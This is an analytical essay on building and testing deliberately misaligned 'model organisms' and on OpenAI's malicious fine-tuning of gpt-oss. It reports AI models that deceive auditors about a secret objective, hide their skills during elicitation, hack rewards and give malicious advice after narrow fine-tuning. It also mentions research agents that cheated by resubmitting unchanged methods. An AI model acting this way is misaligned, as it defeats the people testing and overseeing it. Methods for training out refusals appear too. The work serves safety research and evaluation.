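Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were proposing to build models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. They agreed that they were, but replied that the models were too weak to cause serious harm, even if made deceptive. The best models of 2023 still failed ARC's replication test. The team planned only to fine-tune existing models, which it did not expect to make them much more capable. It also assumed that nobody would release the resulting models, so the remaining danger was that a model might manipulate the researchers or break out of its data centre. The team argued for starting early, with the smallest models that could show deception, since the risk would only grow.

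This was a sensible argument in 2023, but its main premise no longer holds for the strongest models. During tests in 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computers of real organisations, although nobody had trained them to be misaligned. Planting a fault may still add little skill, but that is not very reassuring if the model was already skilled enough to do harm. Keeping the model private still helps, but it doesn't stop the model from breaking out by itself, which was a remote possibility in 2023 and is now the main concern.

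The advice to use the smallest suitable model has held up much better. A small model does not become more dangerous when a company builds a larger one, so the old argument still covers a good deal of research, but researchers now have to make it for each model, with evidence. They could require a model to fail a set of tests for dangerous skills before they plant any fault in it. ARC's test served much the same purpose in 2023. The tests should come before the training because a model that has learned to deceive might also hide what it can do.

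Some faults may appear only in capable models. To behave well only during tests, for example, a model must recognize when it is being tested, and the smallest model that can do this reliably may already be good at other things. For a fault like that, researchers can't rely on the model being too weak to do harm, so the case for building it depends entirely on containment. Hubinger and colleagues themselves said the objections would be worth revisiting once the work had made some progress.

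### The comparison with testing atomic bombs

One critic of model organisms has compared building them to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The critic worried most about a proposal to let deliberately misaligned models work for long periods in live environments, and thought theory was a better way forward.

Comparing most work on planted faults to bomb tests is unfair. A successful bomb test gives its owner a weapon, but a laboratory that teaches a small model to hide an insult gains nothing it could use against anyone. Theory can't fully replace such experiments. Hubinger and colleagues complained that researchers were choosing projects based on philosophical arguments because they didn't have even a toy example of a seriously deceptive model. They needed examples to find out which arguments were wrong.

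But training a model in a harmful skill does resemble a bomb test. An attacker would want the resulting model, and rivals who hear of a success learn that the method works. The critic is also right about live environments, because researchers who give a misaligned model plenty of time and real access to other systems lose much of the safety they gained by choosing a weak model.

### People who never agreed to the risk

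If a dangerous variant escapes, it may harm people who had never heard of the experiment. ARC faced a small version of this problem in 2023 while testing GPT-4. When the model tried to trick people into giving up their passwords, its targets were ARC staff or friends who had agreed to take part. But it also dealt with workers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, who did not know about the test and had not agreed to it. An ARC employee passed on every message and would have stepped in if the model had written anything upsetting, so the workers were probably in no danger.

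The Nuremberg Code, which governs experiments on human subjects, requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem and that the experiment promise results no other method could provide. Lipsitch and Galvani argue that these principles apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the wider public, since the code was written for a known group of participants. They wanted an international discussion of the acceptable risk that was not dominated by the people who perform or fund such research.

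Defenders of a variant can reply that the public has not consented to the release of a badly tested model either. This repeats ARC's argument, and it is somewhat persuasive when the release will happen anyway. For instance, when a company's open-weight model is already public, a government laboratory that studies it is responding to a risk it did not create.

A developer can't use that reply so easily about its own model, because it controls both risks. It could choose not to build the variant and not to release the model. If it would otherwise have held the model back, building the variant makes a release possible rather than preventing a bad one. The company then takes much of the profit, while strangers bear part of the accident risk. The break-even rule has no term for who gains and who loses, so an exchange can pass it even if the losers would have refused.

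Developers cannot ask everyone in the world for permission, and a society that required this would have no power stations or airlines. They can, however, keep the possible harm to outsiders within the range of risks that the law already lets companies impose, and accept liability for it. If the worst plausible accident is far beyond that range, the developer's belief that the experiment is worthwhile is not enough, and a body that answers to the public should decide whether to run it.

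### Judging one's own case

All the numbers in the break-even rule are estimates, and the people who make them usually want to do the work. In the starting example, the limit was 1.5 per cent. Two changes, neither of which would look outrageous in a proposal, together raise it to 6 per cent: putting the chance that the model is too dangerous at 10 per cent instead of 5, and assuming that the safer test would catch 20 per cent of such models instead of 50.

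A developer may have incentives both for and against building a dangerous variant. Researchers who study deception may want a striking result. Their employer wants to release its product, and a variant that reveals a serious danger could delay the release for months. The company might therefore be tempted to build too few variants, or weak ones that produce reassuring answers. A reviewer should ask both whether the variant is too dangerous and whether it is good enough to reveal the problem.

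The usual remedy is to have somebody else check. The US rules of 2017 required an independent expert review of each dangerous experiment, but the text in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* allows the review to be "internal or external", so an institution could use its own reviewers. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that outsiders can also build their own model organisms to test a company's safety methods. They wouldn't need the company's strongest model, which lowers the risk.

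Even without an outside reviewer, a team can make it harder to fool itself. Before training starts, it can write down its estimates, the result that would stop the release and the number of runs it plans. If it later wants 10,000 runs instead of 100, it would have to redo the calculation.

### When ten groups decide separately

Even if each group decides carefully, the overall result can be bad. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody. All the groups mean well, but each may misjudge whether the step is a good idea. The step happens if even one group is too optimistic about it, so the most optimistic group in effect decides for the rest.

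If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. To bring that down to 10 per cent, each group could be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

Real groups are not independent, because AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the true figure would be lower than 65 per cent. The problem is worse when the act is publishing a dangerous model's parameters or the recipe for training it, because once one group does so, the other nine cannot prevent the harm by holding back. A variant that stays in a sandbox does harm only if something goes wrong, though the chance of an accident somewhere rises with the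 number of groups that build one.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The groups can share their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If they can't share it, each should imagine that it is the most optimistic group and ask whether it would still go ahead if all the others had said no. In a simplified model with four groups, the best policy was for a group to act only when the project looked better than neutral by the size of a typical error. A majority vote would work too. If ten groups are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, again independently, the chance that six or more are wrong together is about 0.015 per cent.

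American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote raises the problem of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only groups able to do the work can vote, the result may favour going ahead, because those who thought the work a bad idea never acquired the ability. In AI, such a rule would exclude any laboratory that had decided against building dangerous variants, as well as everyone who might suffer from an accident.

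They also admit that progress has often come from people who defied the majority, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is ignoring a danger may feel they are in the same position. But Ellsberg released documents that already existed, and a researcher can usually raise the alarm about existing models without building a more dangerous one.

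The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten reviewers can veto a test, the most pessimistic of them decides, and developers will release models that a useful test would have stopped. Majority vote is a better rule for a contained experiment, where the harm is limited and the work can be stopped. Publishing a dangerous model can't be undone, so there is more reason to let a single well-founded objection delay it. Once one group has run a careful test and shared the general result, other groups have much less reason to build their own variant.

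## Raising a model's harmful skills to find the ceiling

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to raise it, so other groups can avoid repeating a test only if the original testers brought out the most the model can do. For an open-weight model, testers also have to account for how others may modify it after release.

### Why the released version can mislead

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this describes only the version the developer releases, but users can modify an open-weight model. Refusals can also hide a skill, as they did when gpt-oss scored zero in biology. Limited testing can miss a skill too, because a model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail at something it could do with a web browser and a few retries.

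*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse a model by their resources. Ordinary users rely on published tricks, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on modest equipment, professional teams can retrain it thoroughly, and a few actors have resources comparable to the developer's own. Testing only for what ordinary users can do themselves is not enough, even though they are by far the most numerous group, because a professional team can retrain the model once and publish the result for them to download.

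The framework therefore treats tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before anyone releases a model's weights. It was written by people at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and would have to pay for such tests itself.

Closed models can have the same weakness if the company lets customers fine-tune them through an online service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that undid safety training in this way for less than 20 US cents, and argues that restricting open-weight models therefore misses the real problem. That is a good reason to run the same tests on closed models that customers can fine-tune. But the company can still close an account or withdraw the model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

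### From better prompts to further training

Capability elicitation ranges from rewording a question to months of specialised training. The stronger methods give better evidence about what an attacker could achieve, but they also leave behind more material that could be misused.

| What testers do | What the result shows | What it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Question the released model | What an ordinary user gets | Almost nothing |
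| Improve the prompts and allow many attempts | What a persistent user could get | Prompts that others could reuse |
| Add tools, such as a web browser | What a skilled developer could build around the model | The model can now act, so it needs a sandbox |
| Train out its refusals | What it can do when it is willing | A stripped copy that somebody could steal |
| Train it in the harmful field | Roughly what a well-funded attacker could make | New skill, in a copy that somebody could steal |

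If a model gives dangerous help as soon as somebody improves the prompt, the developer already knows there is a problem and does not need to train the skill further. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, because a stronger method might have changed it. It therefore makes sense to start with the mildest method and go on to training only if the results so far are reassuring.

Training does seem to reveal more than prompting. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning was generally the most effective way to recover skills that researchers had hidden in a model. But a low score after training isn't conclusive. Jang and colleagues taught models to underperform deliberately, and in a simulation of OpenAI's biology test, these models kept their skill hidden throughout training meant to draw it out. Because the researchers had taught the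 models to do this, the result does not suggest that gpt-oss did the same. The researchers could also detect the underperformance by monitoring the models, and a different kind of training quickly recovered the skill. A developer that gets a surprisingly low score should therefore try another method before relying on that score.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model in harmful fields, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a good deal of extra training. The researchers took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's most effective training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss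 models.

OpenAI tracks severe risks in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The study left out self-improvement, where gpt-oss was far from the company's "High" level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. For the other two, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They trained out the refusals and also trained a separate copy for each field. The biology copy learned to use a web browser while working on biology problems. The cybersecurity copy worked at a command line on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions, since a model with a browser could look them up.

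They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent an attacker who had got round a closed model's refusals. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The table combines the paper's results with those in the model card. OpenAI used the release version of gpt-oss for the card and a near-final version for the paper, so the two sets of figures do not match exactly.

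| Test | Expert score | Trained copy against experts | Trained copy against o3 | Trained copy against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | About level with all three |
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | 63% or 80%, depending on the measure | Between the two | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
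| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Not compared | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Not measured | Not compared | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained copy did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But according to the model card, SecureBio found the copy less reliable and less thorough than o3.

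Training made a large difference in biology, mainly because the copy stopped refusing and could use a browser. It remained weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training for that skill.

In cybersecurity, training made hardly any difference. The copy improved slightly on the professional challenges, but by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The copy did not try to use its browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers tried several other elicitation methods, but none added more than four percentage points.

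An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues used this formula:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If the attempts are independent, α is 1. It is lower if a model that misreads a challenge tends to misread it again. If p is 10 per cent, an attacker needs 14 attempts to have at least a 75 per cent chance of success when α is 1, but 174 when α is 0.5. The researchers fitted the formula to their own results and estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 per cent on the professional set. Somebody searching a downloaded program for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but somebody trying to break into a live network without being noticed probably could not.

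### Why falling short of o3 supported release

OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make did no better overall than o3, then gpt-oss was probably below High too, even in the hands of a skilled attacker. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and reached that conclusion.

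This reasoning is convincing for cybersecurity. Neither model could complete even one simulated network attack without hints, so both were probably a long way from being able to attack real organisations on their own. An attacker with somewhat better methods than OpenAI's would still have been far from producing a model that could do so.

The margin was much narrower in biology. METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC's work on GPT-4, said o3 was close to the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A copy of gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 may therefore have been only slightly below the threshold, and a modest improvement in elicitation could have put it above.

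The threshold for counting a model as dangerous may also be too high for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for them than for closed models, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off users. On that view, gpt-oss could be no more capable than o3 and still be less safe to release. Wallace and colleagues accepted part of this argument. Because OpenAI could do little about misuse after the release, they gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had.

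### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another gives them little extra help. Marginal risk therefore depends as much on other companies' models as on the one being tested.

OpenAI at first compared the trained copy of gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the trained copy generally did better. While OpenAI was still working on gpt-oss, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's own tests showed that they were competitive with the trained copy. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen because these two models were now available, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the biological skills of open-weight models significantly, though Wallace and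 colleagues thought that it might still add a little.

Their comparison probably made the marginal risk look larger than it was. They had trained gpt-oss in biology but not the three rival models, which an attacker could also have trained. Giving all four the same training would have been fairer, but the researchers said they lacked the capacity. On most of the tests, at least one rival scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss without a browser, or better. Tse and colleagues say that most developers still don't compare their models systematically with what is already available.

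A more serious problem is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a score of 50 on some test marks real danger and the best open-weight model scores 32. Five companies then release models, each four points better than the last. Each company can truthfully say it added only four points, but the fifth model scores 52. Each release also makes the next one look more acceptable, so a company can lower its marginal risk by waiting for a competitor to go first. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this problem. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

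Open-weight models have improved a great deal in cybersecurity since OpenAI's study. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a later government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in a different simulation with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the testing agencies called the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June 2026, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Forkast, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

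Steps in the simulation differ in difficulty, and the scores are not directly comparable with those of gpt-oss. Still, a new open-weight model that matched Kimi K3 would now pose little marginal cybersecurity risk, even though it could do things that no model in OpenAI's 2025 comparison could.

A developer that is unsure about the risk can widen access to a model in stages before deciding whether to publish the weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then gave wider access through an online service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety tests. Until then, it could still have changed its mind.

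### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training material, and the results and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss later, after getting the reviewers' advice. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

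METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the test on published laboratory protocols. o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests then in use but not on this one, so its result could easily have decided whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The company also added training closer to what the test measured, described its imagined attacker more precisely and separated refusals from genuine failures.

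OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table shows eight, and METR considered one more partly addressed. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. It turned down a request to let models choose the best of several attempts in every test, because it expected little improvement. OpenAI may have been right, since the method had helped only slightly in the cybersecurity tests, but the omission leaves some doubt about how high the copies could have scored in the other tests.

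OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for rating a model as High. It replied that it considers all the evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

The missing criteria matter because the choice of expert baseline can reverse a result. In the test of little-known practical knowledge, every model scored above 63 per cent, the 80th percentile for individual experts. None scored above 80 per cent, which the experts achieved when their most common answer counted as the group's. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed unless they know which of these figures OpenAI uses. Even the 54 per cent baseline for published protocols is unclear, because the paper describes it as a high individual score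 and the model card describes it as the experts' consensus.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review before publication. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The review is good evidence that outsiders improved the method, but it does not independently confirm that gpt-oss was below High, because METR could not see the threshold for High.

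### How far to trust the result

The scores in Wallace and colleagues' estimate of the worst case show only what one team managed with the time, data and tools it had. They show that attackers could reach at least that level, but they don't rule out a higher one. OpenAI says in its model card that the scores on the hacking challenges are probably lower bounds. The researchers had a fairly small set of training material, with no examples of real, unreported software flaws, and they gave the copies only simple tools.

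The attacker that OpenAI's researchers imagined may also have been too weak. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but it could have far better data than the researchers did, and the study did not cover this case.

To limit what gpt-oss knew, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material before training and cut some related data by about half. An attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge. To see whether the cut had mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is similar in general ability but did not have the same reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that an attacker might gain little by putting the data back, but also that removing it gave little protection. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about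 filtering. They cite recent studies in which models that had never seen hazardous material resisted hostile fine-tuning much better than models corrected afterwards. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because cutting related data by half is a weaker measure.

High scores can overstate the real danger. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, and a model that can explain a laboratory error in writing may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of practical work. Hacking challenges are also much simpler than a company's network. But benchmarks can also understate the danger. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), most earlier biology studies tested models with single questions, which overlooks attackers who combine the strengths of several models. Trials in which people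 use a model to complete a realistic task, like the one Anthropic ran, measure the danger better, but they take longer and usually involve few participants.

The ceiling can also rise after a model is released. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open-weight model could close about 40 per cent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry, and more as frontier models improved. A model that passed every test at release may therefore become more useful to criminals a year later without any change by its developer.

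A developer cannot measure future improvements to a model, but it can allow for them by releasing the model only if it passes the tests with some margin. For gpt-oss, the margin was larger in cybersecurity than in biology. Tse and colleagues also recommend that, before release, developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they make an important change to the model's training, its tools or how people will access it. After release, it is too late to keep the weights from attackers, but new test results can still help warn defenders.

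## Training bad behaviour into a model to study it

Extra training can show how capable a model might become, but not whether it has a hidden fault. To study hidden faults, researchers use "model organisms", which are models they have fine-tuned to have a particular fault. They check that the original model lacks the fault, then try methods of detecting or treating it. Medical researchers similarly give laboratory mice a rare disease so that they have as many sick animals as they need and can compare treated ones with untreated ones.

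One proposed treatment, which had looked useful against flattery, is consistency training. It teaches a model to give the same answer however the user phrases the question. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models with four kinds of planted fault. To plant one of them, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right and the model agreed, then checked whether it also agreed with users who were wrong. As the title says, the treatment can entrench a fault that is already there. A developer who had tested it only on well-behaved models could easily have missed this.

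### Four degrees of realism

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Anthropic's 2023 proposal, ranks the evidence from specimens by four degrees of realism. The table gives examples of these degrees. Several examples involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task.

| How the fault arose | Example | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trained or instructed the model to misbehave | A model behaves well in training and then pursues another goal, as instructed | A model is able to behave this way |
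| It appeared in a set-up that favours it | A model learns to cheat where cheating is easy to discover | The fault can arise without direct teaching, at least in those conditions |
| It appeared in ordinary training | A model learns to cheat in training much like that of a commercial assistant | Developers may well meet the fault in their own products |
| It appeared despite training against it | A model learns to cheat only when nobody would catch it | The precautions that the developers tried do not work |

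Under the proposal, researchers would start by giving the model as much help as it needs to misbehave, then withdraw the help step by step. The amount of help it still needs roughly measures how far ordinary models are from developing the fault by themselves. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and map which combinations produce the fault.

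A failed attempt is also informative. If researchers trained hidden goals into models and safety training removed every one, hidden goals would seem less of a threat, though the researchers might simply have trained them in badly.

A fault that researchers trained in directly is good enough for testing a detection tool. But in the proposal, specimens were also meant to convince governments and companies that the risks are real, and the lower degrees are weak evidence of that.

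### Emergent misalignment

The best-known models of this kind were first made by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The code was not labelled as insecure. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers complained about a husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow subject produces bad behaviour far outside it.

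The altered GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original almost never did. The altered model had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests, because it still refused to give a recipe for napalm. Models that the researchers fine-tuned to stop refusing gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the altered GPT-4o did.

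A fault that shows up in only 6 per cent of answers is hard to study. If a treatment halved the rate to 3 per cent, researchers would need about 745 answers each from the treated and untreated models to detect the improvement, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of spotting a real difference. To detect a fall from 40 to 20 per cent, they would need about 80 from each. The answers also have to make sense, since a model that produces garbled text may be broken rather than misaligned. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said that the early models were not coherent.

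In June 2025 researchers at Imperial College London reported making models better suited to this kind of study by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. According to Quanta Magazine, these models gave malicious answers 40 per cent of the time and were more coherent than those trained on insecure code.

These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent for a medical specimen, 34.5 for a financial one and 27.3 for a sports one, from eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites an analysis in which the rate shifted substantially when different judges marked the same answers, or when the cut-off for a bad answer changed. The same analysis found that the usual measure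 does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper compares each specimen with a model trained on similar but harmless material, which is a sensible precaution because any damage from fine-tuning itself should appear in both.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. OpenAI's researchers suggested that a model picks up many personalities from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens an immoral one. They also found that further fine-tuning could reverse the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether either the effect or its reversal is robust.

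These models belong to the second degree on the 2023 scale. The researchers chose training data that led the models to recommend antifreeze, though nobody taught them to do so. The models are close to the third degree, because a company could fine-tune a model on careless medical advice without noticing. The work is therefore useful even without an agreed explanation. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one job should test its behaviour on unrelated questions before releasing it.

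### The advantages of a small specimen

The 2023 proposal relied on its models being too weak to do serious harm, and small models still are. A small model that recommends drinking antifreeze is dangerous to anyone who follows its advice, but it can't carry out a plan of its own. University groups can also afford to train small models, so outsiders can check a company's results.

Emergent misalignment does not require a very large model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines several models, including some with seven and eight billion parameters that were trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. The change to the model can also be tiny. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work that produced the effect by training a single adapter of the simplest kind, a small set of numbers added to the model while its original parameters stay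 fixed. Researchers have a better chance of finding out what went wrong when they have so few numbers to inspect.

But a problem may not show up in a small model. In the insecure-code experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often than the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did not misbehave unless the researchers asked for code. A team that had tested only GPT-4o mini might have concluded that narrow training was harmless. Training on bad advice later did produce misbehaviour in small models, which suggests trying different training data on a small model before moving to a larger one.

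Some models trained to misbehave are much larger. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic made a misaligned model in its powerful Opus class, which misbehaved severely in simulated tests. Larger models of this kind are more like real products, and their safety depends more on containment.

### A model with a secret objective

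In 2025 Anthropic used a model organism to test people rather than a treatment. It trained a version of Claude to get high scores from reward models, programs that rate a model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases for these programs and taught Claude about them. One was rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, whatever the dish. Claude learned to exploit the biases, and the researchers then trained it not to admit this. The work took several months.

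Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its parameters and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite a long effort.

The result is discouraging for anyone who has to audit a model through a chat window. However, it comes from only four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data, so it is unclear which of the two they needed. Anthropic's own auditors would have both, but a government tester or an outside reviewer might have neither.

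One method that worked was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers had trained it to hide its objective only when it spoke as the assistant, and in the user's role it sometimes revealed the objective. This method revealed something in 1.2 per cent of samples, and a related one, in which the model completes a text about the assistant, did so in 11.4 per cent. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a simpler training method to give the same objective to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Both ways of revealing the objective almost always failed on the Llama model. The team found a pattern in its internal activity that appeared when it exploited a bias, but they did not run a blind exercise, so they could not say whether the pattern would have led an auditor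 to the objective.

They also say that methods from the original exercise informed Anthropic's later audits of production models. This is the most direct evidence that the work carried over to real products, but it is a general statement from people working with the company and doesn't identify any fault that an audit caught as a result.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools directly in a larger project, *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, which gave them 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and each attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

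The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete, and gave the investigator the completions. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone, but the investigator ignored it or couldn't tell it from noise. These results would be useful to a company choosing an auditing tool, and tests on ordinary models couldn't have produced them.

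### Studying faults that nobody planted

When a fault is already common in existing models, researchers can study it without training it in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who disguise a harmful request. They looked for small open-weight models that already showed each failure and had plenty of room to improve. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then searched for fixes, with five agents working in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one processor.

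For all ten failures, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed fixes for seven of the failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts.

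The treatments seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a luckier score. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating.

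Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

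This is better evidence of carry-over than the auditing exercise, because it includes a measured result on a large model. But the experiment used an early version, and Anthropic produced the model that customers use with its ordinary training. The agent had also worked to raise the same score used in the comparison, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

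The researchers planted nothing, so the study is not evidence for model organisms. If anything, it weakens the case for building them when a failure is common and easy to measure. Many of the failures it examined also rank high on the 2023 scale, because companies usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the models kept their weaknesses anyway. But Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no established tests, so the agents would have nothing to work on. A secret objective is such a failure, and a planted example may be the only one available.

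### Does a planted fault behave like a natural one?

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) acknowledges that a planted fault may work differently inside a model from one that arises by itself. A model might pursue a harmful goal because it was instructed to, or because it picked up the goal during its original training, and a treatment that works in the first case could fail in the second. The paper proposes planting the same fault in many different ways and trusting the findings that hold for all of them. For example, researchers who produced a fault with written instructions could then train the model to behave that way without them, and see whether the same treatment still works. They should also try to understand what causes the fault, since an explanation is more likely than a single result to apply to new cases.

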